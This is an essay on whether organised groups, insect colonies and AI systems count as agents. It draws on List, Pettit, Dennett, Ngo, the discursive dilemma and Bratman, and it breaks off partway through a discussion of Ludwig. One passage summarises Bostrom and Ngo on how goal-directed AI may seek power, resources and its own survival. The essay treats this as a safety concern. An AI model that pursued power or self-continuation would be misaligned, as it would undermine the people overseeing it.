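# Can a state or institution be an agent? Collective agency, eusocial colonies and goal-directed AI

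## What makes something an agent

People can read the sentence "The company decided to close the plant" in three ways. It could be literally true, so that the company itself weighed the matter and decided. It could be shorthand for what people did, such as nine directors who voted and a chief executive who signed. Or it could be a useful fiction, in which case companies never decide anything, but talking as if they did helps investors and unions predict what will happen next. "France wants a treaty" and "the colony is looking for a nest" have the same three readings.

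Some philosophers hold that groups can literally be agents. Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* describes group agency as the capacity of suitably organised collectives (firms, courts, universities, churches, even whole states) to be goal-directed agents over and above their members. List's main argument is that social science cannot explain such bodies without group agency. Opponents hold that only individuals act. Biologists have a similar dispute about ant and bee colonies, and AI researchers have one about machines. Each dispute depends largely on what something must have or do to count as an agent.

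### Beliefs, goals and the means to act

List defines an agent by three conditions. It has representational states, which encode how things are (its "beliefs"), motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals"), and the ability to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. For example, a person's belief that there is tea in the kitchen and desire for tea together explain why they walk there. The conditions do not include having a brain, feelings or a language.

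List and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who developed this account together, often illustrate it with a robot. The robot described in *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) has one goal, to keep the objects on a table upright. Receptors scan the table top, and when they register a bottle on its side, the robot rolls to it, grips it and lifts it, adjusting for size, shape, distance and direction. Odd lighting can mislead the robot, and it may knock a glass near the edge onto the floor. Pettit still counts it as an agent because, under normal conditions, it reliably registers what is there and reliably responds in a suitable way.

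On Pettit's account, a sunflower that turns to follow the sun is not an agent, because an agent must pursue the same goal through different behaviour as circumstances differ. The sunflower achieves its result as reliably as the robot does, but it adjusts only to the angle of the sun. Pettit leaves to intuition how much the circumstances must differ, so the border between the sunflower and the robot is not sharp.

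Engineers arrived at a similar account. Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. This definition is broader than List and Pettit's, since it includes a vacuum cleaner that sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. But Russell and Norvig also classify agents by their internal design, and the kind they call "model-based, goal-based" closely matches List's conditions. Their example is an automated taxi that stores its passenger's destination and keeps a model of the traffic, including cars it can't currently see. At a junction, it uses the model to work out which turn leads to the destination. It brakes because it predicts a collision, whereas a reflex-based taxi brakes whenever it sees brake lights ahead. This design provides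 a mechanism for the flexibility Pettit describes. When it starts to rain, the goal-based taxi revises its estimate of how well its brakes work and adjusts all the relevant driving, whereas engineers would have to rewrite many of the reflex-based taxi's rules.

Russell and Norvig also caution that "agent" is a tool for analysing systems, not an absolute division of the world into agents and non-agents. One could call a pocket calculator an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", but this would not help anyone understand calculators. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, drop the division altogether and profile each system by how far it has each of seven capacities (representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy). A sponge larva swims toward light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a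 reef, but cannot plan, so its profile is low. A grain of sand carried by the current is a different sort of thing, even if it happens to follow the same path as the larva.

### The intentional stance, and whether it makes agency cheap

Conditions about inner states are hard to check. An auditor could inspect every office of a company without finding anything identifiable as a belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that this kind of search is unnecessary.

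Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on springs or a battery. This assumption fails if the clock is filled with liquid helium, and one then has to return to the physical stance. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's thesis is that if this method yields many reliable predictions of a system's behaviour, the system is a believer in the fullest sense, and nothing more is required.

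The obvious objection is that this makes it very easy to count as an agent. As Stephen Stich puts it in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object qualifies if assuming beliefs and desires usefully predicts its behaviour, whether or not it really has any. Most of the critics' examples come from Dennett himself. The stance works a little on clams, thermostats, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even lightning, which an electrician described to Dennett as wanting the best way to ground. It also works on the lectern in a lecture hall. If we suppose that the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we can correctly predict that it will stay put.

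Dennett replies that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern tells us nothing new, because everyone already knew it would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Attributing them to people, animals and chess computers gives predictions that no other practical method can supply. This raises a second worry, that agency depends on how clever the observer is. Martians with perfect physics could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement without mentioning beliefs. Dennett answers that they would still miss something real. Countless different movements of fingers and vocal cords would have placed the same order for 500 shares and had the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and desires picks out what they have in common.

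Dennett's discussion of the thermostat is probably his most useful for thinking about groups. Connected to other inputs and outputs, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" is hardly about temperature at all. Suppose it also had eyes that recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest dealer. The more such connections it has, the fewer other jobs it could do unaltered, and the more definite the content of its states. Dennett therefore argues that a system the intentional stance predicts well across many situations must have a good deal of organisation inside. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, would exclude the simple cases sooner, by asking whether one mechanical explanation already covers all the behaviour in question. One does for a thermostat, but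 an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of stimulus, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes.

List disagrees with Dennett here. For him, successfully interpreting something as an agent is evidence that it meets the three conditions, and meeting them is what makes it an agent. If Dennett is right, talk of the company's beliefs in the closed plant example stops being a useful fiction once it predicts the company's behaviour reliably and in quantity. Someone who finds such talk useful but false therefore has to accept List's account of agency and argue that companies lack the inner states it requires.

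### Why maximising a utility function is no test

Economists and AI researchers often describe an agent by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and say that a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few consistency axioms behaves as if maximising the expected value of such a function. Their theorem does not show that whatever maximises a utility function has goals.

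Defining an agent as anything that maximises a utility function does not work, because every system maximises one. Take any system, and let π be the rule that gives its action after each history of observations. Define a utility function U over complete histories: U = 1 if every action in the history is the one π prescribes, and U = 0 otherwise. The system scores 1 with certainty, and nothing could score higher. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, and the lectern would do as well. As with the lectern's beliefs, the goal is read off the behaviour afterwards. The claim that a firm maximises profit can turn out false, because profit is defined before anyone looks at the firm, but the claim that it maximises some utility function is true whatever the firm does.

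Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this fact to argue that consistency theorems do not show that advanced AI will be goal-directed. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez grants that the argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. AI Impacts also sees pressure toward goal-directedness, because something that already cares about outcomes does better by its own standards if it makes its preferences consistent. This may be true, but it concerns how systems with goals may develop and doesn't help identify which systems have goals now.

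### A system's own goals

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) distinguishes a system's design objective, which is what someone or evolution built or selected it to do well, from its own goals, which are what the system itself wants to achieve. The utility framework blurs this distinction. Insects maintain complicated societies using instincts that evolution gave them, without needing to understand what those instincts are for. Ngo thinks the same was probably true of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, AI systems that played video games very well. A program might also gain power by making a fortune on the stock market without having power as a goal.

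Definitions of an AI agent fall on both sides of this distinction. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven, including one from 1999 in which agents act to meet their "design objectives" and one from 1997 in which they pursue their "own agenda". List and Pettit's robot easily meets the 1999 definition, but it is much less clear that standing bottles up is its own agenda and not just its builders'. The origin of a goal cannot settle the question, though, because evolution helped shape human goals too. Chai and Railton note that people still specify the end goals of most AI agents, as a passenger does for a driverless car, and leave the system to form sub-goals and plans.

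To find out what a system itself is after, Ngo thinks, one has to look at how it thinks. The intentional stance needs prior knowledge of which goals are likely, and people have that for other people but not for a neural network with a trillion parameters. A system can also be trying to do something and doing it badly, which its behaviour alone may not reveal. So Ngo proposes six traits, each a matter of degree:

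- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A physics model trained on third-person data might know a great deal and leave itself out.
- Planning: it considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones. A question-answering program that only ever plans to solve one subproblem and then the next does little of this.
- Consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes. A GPS navigator does so in a small way when it routes drivers around congestion.
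- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects far away and far in the future. A chief executive's job calls for this, over years or decades.
- Coherence: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best. A person torn between impulse and considered judgement is less so, and a group whose members pull in different directions less still.
- Flexibility: it changes its plans as circumstances change. The sphex wasp does not. It leaves a caterpillar at its burrow while it checks inside, and if an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches, the wasp drags it back and checks again, dozens of times over.

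A calculator probably has none of these traits, and most animals have some. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) as traditionally conceived, an AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as humans, has all six. Ngo offers the list as a starting point, not a complete definition. A group can also have these traits, including a group of AI systems.

This fuller sense of agency is the one that matters for AI because it bears on whether a system will seek power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Ngo observes that this makes a system dangerous only if its final goals are large enough to benefit from power and it will pursue power even when that leads to extremes. The bottle robot meets List's three conditions but poses no such danger. Even the six traits don't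 fully determine whether a system will seek power. A highly goal-directed AI that wanted above all to stay subordinate to people might never seek influence, and a system with few of the traits might want power for its own sake.

### Agent, responsible agent, legal person, conscious subject

Agency, moral responsibility, legal personhood and consciousness are separate, but arguments about companies and machines often slide from "it acts" to "it is to blame", "it has rights" or "it feels". A cat stalking a bird is an agent, but nobody holds it morally responsible, because it cannot reason about what it ought to do. The law confers legal personhood, so a shell company with no staff can own a building and be sued over it while doing nothing that looks like pursuing a goal. A newborn baby is conscious and a legal person years before anyone could fairly blame it for anything.

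List distinguishes the four and reaches a different conclusion about each. In List's view, organised groups and some AI systems are already agents. List tentatively argues that, under certain conditions, they might also be morally responsible and hold limited legal rights. Consciousness would be a reason to give an AI system a stronger moral status, but List regards that case as very hypothetical. Someone can therefore accept that the company decided to close the plant without accepting that the company is conscious, and the fact that companies have no feelings does not show that they cannot act.

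### Crowds, joint actions and group agents

Most collections of people are not candidates for agency. Treating the pedestrians on a street at a given moment as one agent explains nothing about where any of them goes. In joint action, such as when workers strike or villagers together provide a public good, people do act together and may share intentions, but List attributes the agency to the individuals.

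Pettit uses a rescue to distinguish people who merely act together from a group agent. People on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Nobody can save the child alone, but the obvious plan is to form a human chain, and each person can see that enough others will join, so they form one and save the child. Nothing about the group determines what it would have done with a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff during a hike. One can only guess what plan those particular people would have chosen. A corporation, church or club also has what Pettit calls a plan for making plans, meaning procedures that determine how it will pursue its purposes and revise its view of things in new situations, even as its members change. The members need not agree with one another. For List, deep quarrels inside a group do not count against its agency as long as outsiders still need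 to treat it as an agent to explain what it does.

Pettit's question also applies to the plant. Suppose a buyer had appeared a week before the vote, or half the board had just retired. If the company's procedures and standing aims largely determine what it would have done, the company is at least a candidate for agency. But "the company decided" is shorthand for what the directors decided if the outcome would have depended entirely on what those nine people came up with together.

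## The case that organised groups are agents in their own right

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the philosopher Peter French gave an early and influential defence of the view that corporations have intentions of their own. He was arguing against a consensus among analytic philosophers, most of whom assumed that "the company decided to close the plant" was at best shorthand. Townsend recalls in *Groups with minds of their own making* that they regarded the idea of a group with a mind of its own as false, unscientific, and politically dangerous because it might encourage totalitarian movements.

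### How a vote becomes a company's decision

French's argument starts from a corporation's "internal decision structure". One part is the organisation chart, which sets out who holds which post, who reports to whom and who has to approve what. The other is a set of rules for recognising when something counts as the corporation's decision. Some of these rules are procedural, such as the rule that a board vote counts only at a properly called meeting. Others come from the corporation's basic policies.

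When the nine directors vote to close the plant, the physical event is that people in a room raise their hands. It is also correct to describe this event as the company deciding to close the plant, because the people are directors, the meeting is in order, and the motion fits the company's policy on loss-making sites. If the same nine people had agreed on the closure over dinner, the company would not yet have decided anything. The rules of football similarly make a ball's crossing a line count as a goal.

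The structure also separates the company's reasons from the directors' reasons. One director might vote for closure to please the chair, and another out of dislike for the plant's manager, but the company's reasons are only those that passed through the structure, such as the finance department's report on losses and the policy that made those losses matter. French's example was Gulf Oil joining a uranium cartel. The executives who voted could each have had private motives, while the corporation's reason was profit.

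Pettit sees French's structure as broadly the same as the "plan for making plans" that distinguishes a corporation from the rescuers on the beach. But a sceptic can accept nearly everything French wrote. If "the company decided" is true whenever the right people vote in the right way, perhaps it means only that they voted that way. French showed how individual acts can count as corporate ones, but it takes a further argument to show that the company has beliefs and goals that differ from those of the people who vote.

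### List's argument from explanation

List offers an argument with two premises:

1. We cannot make sense of the behaviour of certain organised collectives without ascribing agency to them.
2. If we cannot explain something's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it really has that property.

It follows that we have a provisional justification for believing that these collectives really are agents.

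Premise 1 is partly a claim about social science. Economists apply the same model of rational choice to firms as to people. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm fits the textbook picture of a self-interested maximiser better than any human does. International relations scholars often model the Cold War as a two-player game between the United States and the Soviet Union. In organisation theory, Morrison and Mota explain what firms do in terms of a "corporate mind", which they define as a set of long-lived beliefs about how the world is and intentions about how it will be.

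These examples show that ascribing agency to groups is useful, but premise 1 requires it to be indispensable, which means we would have to lose some explanation by giving it up. Economists might model a firm as one agent simply because it saves them work.

Suppose the company has had three different boards, and under each it closed every plant that had lost money for three years running. We could explain each closure by the motives of the nine directors who voted on it. That would give us 27 sets of motives, but it wouldn't explain why the closures follow a pattern or tell us what a fourth board will probably do. "The company wants to stay profitable and believes this plant won't recover" covers all the closures at once. An individualist will reply that facts about people explain the pattern too, because each new director inherits the policy, expects colleagues to follow it and would suffer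 for ignoring it. This is a serious rival explanation, and we can't dismiss it by pointing to how economists write. Premise 1 therefore has to be argued case by case, by comparing how well the two kinds of explanation let us explain and predict what a group does.

Premise 2 comes from a more general principle, that we should consult our best scientific theories of a domain to find out what exists in it. Physicists can't explain certain phenomena without gravity and electromagnetic fields, which gives us reason to think that both are real. Premise 2 isn't refuted by idealisations such as frictionless surfaces, or the "representative household" whose choices stand in for those of millions of real ones in macroeconomics. Scientists use these in explanations without believing they exist, but they can also do without them. When physicists include friction, for example, their predictions improve.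 We can likewise ask whether our predictions about firms improve when we include the individual directors.

Both sides largely accept this way of settling the matter. Lars Moen (2023), who thinks that group agents are fictions, also starts from a principle of parsimony, so his dispute with List is mostly about premise 1. Other opponents reject group agency for different reasons. Pettit's *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014) distinguishes people who take talk of group agency as metaphor, people who think the agency belongs to one or more particular individuals, and people who think that social theory can do without group agents. List's argument applies most directly to the third view.

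List calls the justification provisional because there may be special reasons to distrust a theory's picture of the world. The old complaints that Townsend describes might be such reasons. One is that the idea of group minds is politically dangerous, which is a reason to be careful with it but not evidence that it is false. Another is that group minds are unscientific, which would be a good reason for doubt if group agency required some extra substance beyond the group's members. List and Pettit deny that it does. Their explanation of how a group can differ from its members without any extra substance begins with a puzzle about courts.

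### The discursive dilemma

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed that a court with several judges can give different verdicts depending on how it counts their votes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use their example of a breach of contract case. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct was of a kind that would breach it. Three judges vote as follows:

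| | Valid contract? | Conduct in breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. Judge 2, for example, thinks there was no valid contract, although the conduct would have breached one. But majorities hold that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that the defendant is not liable. Anyone who accepted the law and held all three views would be contradicting themselves.

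The contradiction arises because different majorities support the two premises. Judges 1 and 3 accept the contract and judges 2 and 3 accept the breach, so only judge 3 accepts both. This doesn't require an unusual set of opinions. A judge can take four consistent positions on the two premises, which gives 64 combinations for three judges, and 6 of them produce the contradiction. If all the combinations were equally likely, that would be about 9% of cases.

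A group can differ from its members even more, by accepting every condition for a decision that they all reject. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) describes three workers who own their company and are considering giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. The first worker doubts only that the measure would work, the second only that the danger is serious, and the third only that the loss is bearable. Each condition therefore passes by two votes to one, but all three workers vote against the sacrifice.

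A group can avoid this on any single occasion by voting only on what to do, since members often agree on that while disagreeing about why. Pettit replies that the problem then arises over time. Suppose a political party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to increase other spending. A third of the members want to pay for more defence by cutting other spending, a third want to cut defence and spend more elsewhere, and a third want higher taxes and more of both. If the party rules out borrowing, each of these positions is consistent, but following the majority on every vote would commit the party to increasing both kinds of spending without raising taxes, which is inconsistent.

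Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. Any group that reasons about connected questions must either follow its members' votes on every question and risk contradicting itself, or keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule its members.

### Why no similar voting rule avoids it

A natural reaction is to blame majority voting and look for a better rule. List and Pettit proved that a large family of rules has the same problem. Their setting is a group of at least two people who have to judge at least two independent propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q" and its negation. They assume that every member's judgments meet three standards. The judgments are complete, which means that the member accepts either each proposition or its negation. They are consistent, so the member never accepts both. And they are deductively closed, so the member accepts every proposition on the list that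 follows from the ones already accepted. The question is whether some rule can turn any such collection of individual judgments into group judgments that meet the same standards, while satisfying three further conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of complete, consistent and closed individual judgments, however much the members disagree.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which views. If two members swapped all their judgments, the result would stay the same.
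- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

No rule satisfies all of these at once. The three judges can be used to sketch the proof. Let P be "there was a valid contract" and Q be "the conduct was in breach". Systematicity means that the result for a proposition can depend only on which judges support it, and anonymity means that it can depend only on how many do. Any two propositions with the same number of supporters must therefore get the same result. In the table, P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters (judges 1 and 2 in the last case), so the court must accept all three propositions or none.

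If the court accepts all three propositions, it accepts P and Q separately, so closure commits it to "P and Q". This contradicts "not both P and Q", which it has also accepted. If it accepts none of the three, it has not accepted "not both P and Q", so completeness commits it to "P and Q". Closure then commits it to P, which it has declined to accept.

The proof extends to five, seven or more members by adding people in pairs, with one of each pair accepting both P and Q and the other rejecting both. This keeps the three totals equal. In a group with an even number of members, half can accept "P and Q" and half its negation. The two propositions then have equal support, so the group accepts both or neither, which again makes it either inconsistent or incomplete.

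Majority voting satisfies the three conditions on the rule, except that ties need handling. So do a two-thirds rule, a unanimity rule and even a rule that adopts whatever a minority believes. Each of them therefore produces, for some combination of opinions, judgments that are incomplete, inconsistent or not closed. The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's earlier theorem about combining people's rankings of options, but it concerns judgments about what is true.

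Systematicity is the condition most open to question, as List and Pettit acknowledge. The law makes liability depend on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached, so it is odd to require a court to settle all three questions in the same way. But dropping that requirement doesn't remove the general difficulty. In Pettit's account of the later theorems, roughly any procedure that derives the group's view on each issue from the members' views on that same issue is prone to a similar problem.

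### How groups stay consistent

Real courts and boards usually avoid contradicting themselves, so they must be giving up one of the conditions. List and Pettit examine what giving up each one would involve.

A group can give up universal domain by bringing its members' opinions into alignment, which doesn't require full agreement. It must only be possible to arrange the members from left to right so that, on every proposition, all those in favour are on one side of all those against. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is then in the majority on every proposition. The majority's views are therefore the same as that person's, and they are consistent because that person's views are. The three judges in the contract case can't be arranged this way. Discussion might change their opinions enough to make it possible, but no procedure can guarantee that.

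Giving up anonymity means giving someone special authority. If a dictator makes all the group's judgments, they are consistent as long as the dictator's own judgments are. In a milder version, a chair or board decides only when the votes conflict, perhaps subject to appeal. List and Pettit think that many corporations implicitly work like this, with directors keeping the company's positions consistent under the distant threat of a shareholder revolt.

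A group gives up systematicity when it decides some questions first and lets the answers settle the rest. A court that follows the premise-based procedure votes only on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached. A majority says yes to each, so the court finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree with that verdict. The group has to agree on which questions are the premises, and its members may disagree. Someone who is very sure that the defendant should not be liable may treat that as a premise and conclude that there can't have been a breach.

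A group can also give up completeness and take no view on a question unless support for an answer is overwhelming. With k questions, requiring support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members guarantees consistency. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any given accepted proposition, so even if no one rejects more than one, at least one member accepts them all. The group's views can't conflict, because one consistent person holds them all. With three questions and three judges, however, "more than two-thirds" means unanimity, and the court would take no view on contract, breach or liability. List and Pettit also consider groups that tolerate contradictions or refuse to draw conclusions from their own views, but find it hard to see how such views could guide action.

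Pettit prefers a more flexible method, the straw vote. Members vote on each question as it comes up and check the result against what the group has already decided. If it fits, they adopt it for the time being. If it doesn't, they identify the smallest set of conflicting votes and discuss which one to give up. In the contract case, the judges would find that there was a contract and that it was breached, notice that their vote against liability conflicts with those two findings, and reconsider. They could then find the defendant liable, or reverse their finding on the contract, the breach or both. If no judge will change their vote, the conflict remains, and a group that can't resolve such a conflict may have to dissolve.

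Majorities accept "contract", "breach" and "not liable", but these can't all be right. A court that answers all three questions consistently must therefore give at least one answer that most of its judges reject, whatever method it uses. This follows from the table alone. The theorem shows that a court can't avoid such cases by switching to another rule of the same kind.

Pettit's conclusion applies fully only to groups that have to take a position while their members still disagree. A group that can leave some questions unanswered doesn't have to overrule any of its members. And if discussion really changes a judge's mind, the majority changes too, so the group's final view may again be what most members think.

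Pettit argues that groups with a purpose regularly face that situation. They have to judge what to do and how, and sooner or later their past judgments have implications for a new question. A political party, for example, that ignored those implications would become a laughing-stock and lose its hold on supporters. It could stay consistent by revising an old position each time, but nobody would take that seriously for long. So it usually has to let past decisions determine new ones, even against the current wishes of most members. Pettit acknowledges that parties survive some inconsistency. His argument requires only that a group can't be inconsistent as a general practice and still pursue its purpose effectively.

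### How members fix what the group thinks

According to Pettit, even a group view that all the members reject comes entirely from the members and the way they are organised. In technical terms, the group's attitudes supervene on facts about its members and their organisation, which means that the attitudes can't differ unless those facts differ too. If we copied every member of a company exactly, with all their judgments, their relations to one another and their readiness to follow certain procedures, we would also copy everything that the company believes and intends.

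But a group's judgment on one question can depend on its members' judgments on other questions. Compare the court in the table with a second court, where judges 1 and 2 both accept the contract and reject the breach, while judge 3 accepts both. The judges' votes on liability are the same in both courts: no, no and yes. Under the premise-based procedure, the first court finds the defendant liable, while the second finds that there was a contract but no breach, so the defendant is not liable. To work out either court's decision, somebody would need to know the judges' views on the contract and the breach, not just their views on liability.

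They would also need to know the procedure. If the judges in the first court voted directly on liability, the defendant would go free, even though no judge had changed their mind about anything in the case. A group's organisation therefore helps determine what it thinks, which is part of French's point about the internal decision structure.

Intentions work the same way. When the three workers have passed all their conditions, the chair can announce that the group intends to forgo the pay rise, although no worker intends this yet. Because the group can act only through them, the workers will form the intention afterwards, as a result of the group's decision. If "the group intends to forgo the rise" only summarised what the workers already intended, the chair's announcement would be false.

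This refutes one simple form of individualism, the view that a group believes something if all or most of its members do. It doesn't refute the more general claim, which Pettit accepts, that facts about individuals determine everything a group does.

### Which groups qualify

On this account, the pedestrians and strikers in List's earlier examples aren't group agents, and neither is the public. An opinion poll may find that most people want lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. Each person's views may still be consistent, as in the political party example. But it would be silly to accuse the public of contradicting itself, since it has no procedure for reconciling its views and nobody expects it to have one. Pettit calls groups that impose consistency on their collective views "social integrates" and contrasts them with mere aggregates.

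Trade unions and political parties can qualify as agents, as can the kinds of body that List names. Small and temporary groups can qualify too. An appointments committee that exists for a month has to reach a decision that fits its own findings about the candidates. Pettit includes friends arranging a holiday together among groups with a purpose. A tug-of-war team also has a purpose, but it can pursue it without building up a record of judgments that its later judgments must be consistent with.

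Most members of a group need not take part in its decisions. Shareholders and employees, for example, may never vote on anything important. Pettit thinks it is enough that they knowingly go along with the arrangement, which even people with no acceptable alternative can do. A worker who takes a job to avoid starvation doesn't join freely, but still knowingly plays a part in the firm. Pettit thinks this is one way human groups differ from ant colonies, whose members have no such discretion.

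A group under one person's complete control is a harder case. French's structure seems to allow such a group to be an agent, because a company's rules might count the owner's decisions as the company's. Pettit points out that we could equally describe this as a single agent, the owner, with many extra hands. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency* (2019), goes further and says that realists should exclude such groups, along with any group that strictly follows its majority, because their attitudes are only those of the dictator or the majority. So if the chief executive alone decided to close the plant and the board merely signed, the realist case is much weaker than if the decision followed from the company's earlier commitments.

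Even the groups that qualify are unusual agents. Pettit describes them as "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic". They have no perception or memory apart from what their members and records supply. In Pettit's model, they either accept a claim or don't, without degrees of confidence, and they form views only on matters connected with their purposes.

### Is this only a problem about voting?

A sceptic could accept List and Pettit's proof and still deny that it has anything to do with agency. They proved that a certain kind of function doesn't exist. Three friends could enter their opinions about the contract case into a spreadsheet that applies the premise-based procedure. It would return "liable", which two of them reject, and nobody would conclude that there was a fourth thinker. On this view, a court is also just three people and a procedure for combining their opinions.

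The objection is right about the theorem taken alone, because a gap between a group's output and what most members think is not sufficient for agency. It isn't necessary either, since a company whose directors agreed about everything could still have goals and pursue them flexibly. But the dilemma and the theorem show that "the company believes it" can't in general mean "most of its members believe it", which rules out the easiest way of translating talk about groups into talk about members. That makes premise 1 of List's argument more plausible but can't prove it.

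Pettit argues that some groups are agents because of what they do with their judgments. The friends' spreadsheet only produces an answer, whereas the workers' company goes on to buy the safety equipment, budget for lower wages and take the decision into account when it next discusses pay. If it learned that the equipment didn't work, it would have to revise its judgment or its plans. Within its own area, the company forms views in response to evidence, keeps them consistent over time and acts on them to pursue its goals. These are the functional marks of an agent, and they are close to the conditions List applies to people and robots.

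Pettit adds that a group of this sort can commit itself. When an authorised spokesperson announces that the company will honour its warranties, the announcement creates that intention rather than reporting one the company already had. If the company later refuses to pay, it can't excuse itself by saying that it was mistaken about what it intended. Customers and creditors depend on such commitments, which a rule for adding up opinions doesn't produce by itself.

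Pettit considers the objection that the company only functions like an agent and lacks something a real agent needs. It might lack the right material, but there seems to be nothing specially mental about brain cells either. It might lack internal control, without which a puppet that moves like an agent isn't one, but the company's own procedures produce its judgments. Its judgments might also lack definite content, which some philosophers think an internal state can get only from natural selection or training. Pettit replies that the company's judgments get their content from the words in which its members express them.

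These replies are good as far as they go, but the appeal to internal control is open to question. Unlike brain cells, the people who notice the conflict in a straw vote, argue about it and change their votes are already agents. They can have plans for the group that its procedures don't reveal, and those who care mostly about the conclusion have a motive to misreport what they think about the premises. Moen argues that this makes the group's judgments easier to explain by its members' strategies than by any attitudes of its own. If that is generally true, premise 1 fails, even though the theorem stands.

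## The case that only individuals act

Individualists can agree that "the company signed the contract" is true. They think it is true because of things people did, and that a full description of those things leaves no further agent to mention. To defend this view they have to supply that description, and they usually begin with cases much simpler than a company.

### Going to Boston together

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, the philosopher Michael Bratman uses only the plans of two friends to explain how their traveling to Boston together differs from two strangers taking the same plane.

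He starts with how one person manages a long project. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month may not yet know how to get from the airport to her house. The partial plan still guides the person's thinking, because it makes buying a ticket the next problem to solve and rules out a trip to Paris on the same days. Rational planners work out the means in time, avoid plans that they can't carry out together, and don't reconsider a settled plan without new information.

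Bratman argues that these ordinary pressures on individuals are enough to produce joint action when the individuals' intentions have the right content and fit together in the right way. He gives five conditions:

1. Each friend intends that the two of them travel to Boston.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. Locking the other in the boot of a car would get them both there, but it would violate this condition.
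3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Other things being equal, each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

Suppose two friends are travelling together and one can't manage the luggage. The other intends that both of them arrive, and so has a reason to help even without any special kindness. Refusing would be the same sort of failure as never buying a ticket. The friends can still have different reasons for going.

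The fourth condition also answers the objection that I can't intend that *we* go to Boston because I don't control you. If your intention will last as long as mine, I can be fairly confident that we will go if I continue to intend it.

Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient for joint action, not necessary. Sufficient conditions are all an individualist needs to show that people can act together without any new kind of agent. But in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (2008), Bratman limits the theory to small groups without authority relations, which includes a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. A company has a hierarchy, and many of its employees work for the wages and don't care whether its plans succeed. Individualists can therefore build on the theory, but it doesn't yet explain what happens when a company signs a contract.

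### Gilbert's middle position

Margaret Gilbert thinks individual plans leave out what people who share an intention owe each other. Suppose one friend fails to board the plane. For Bratman, this is irrational if the friend does it knowingly while still intending the joint trip. Gilbert thinks the absent friend has also wronged the other, who is entitled to complain. On her account, people share an intention when they are jointly committed to intend something "as a body". One person normally can't cancel a joint commitment alone, so the shared intention can survive even if one of them privately loses interest.

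Bratman accepts that friends who share an intention often have obligations to each other, for instance because they exchanged promises, but he doubts that shared intention always creates them. He raises the cases of people who walk together briefly or share an immoral project. Gilbert can reply that the obligation isn't moral, so two burglars may owe it to each other to turn up even though morality requires both to stay at home.

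According to Fourie's (2026) summary in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Gilbert's joint commitment creates a "plural subject" distinct from the individuals who enter it. This puts Gilbert closer to the realists than Bratman is. But two people on a short walk can form a plural subject, whereas Pettit's group agents need procedures for forming new plans and views. For List and Pettit, the walk is only a joint action. An individualist might also accept that the walkers have obligations but say that these hold only between the two of them.

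### How a company signs a contract

Kirk Ludwig tries to extend individualism to institutions by analysing the sentences people use about them. "The directors lifted the table" has two readings, which differ in where the event comes in:

- Separately: for each director, there was a lifting of the table of which that director was the agent.
- Together: there was a lifting of the table of which every director, and nobody else, was an agent.

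The second reading requires one event with several agents, but not a single agent made up of several people. In *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form* (2017), Ludwig defends this "multiple agents" analysis against three proposed counterexamples.

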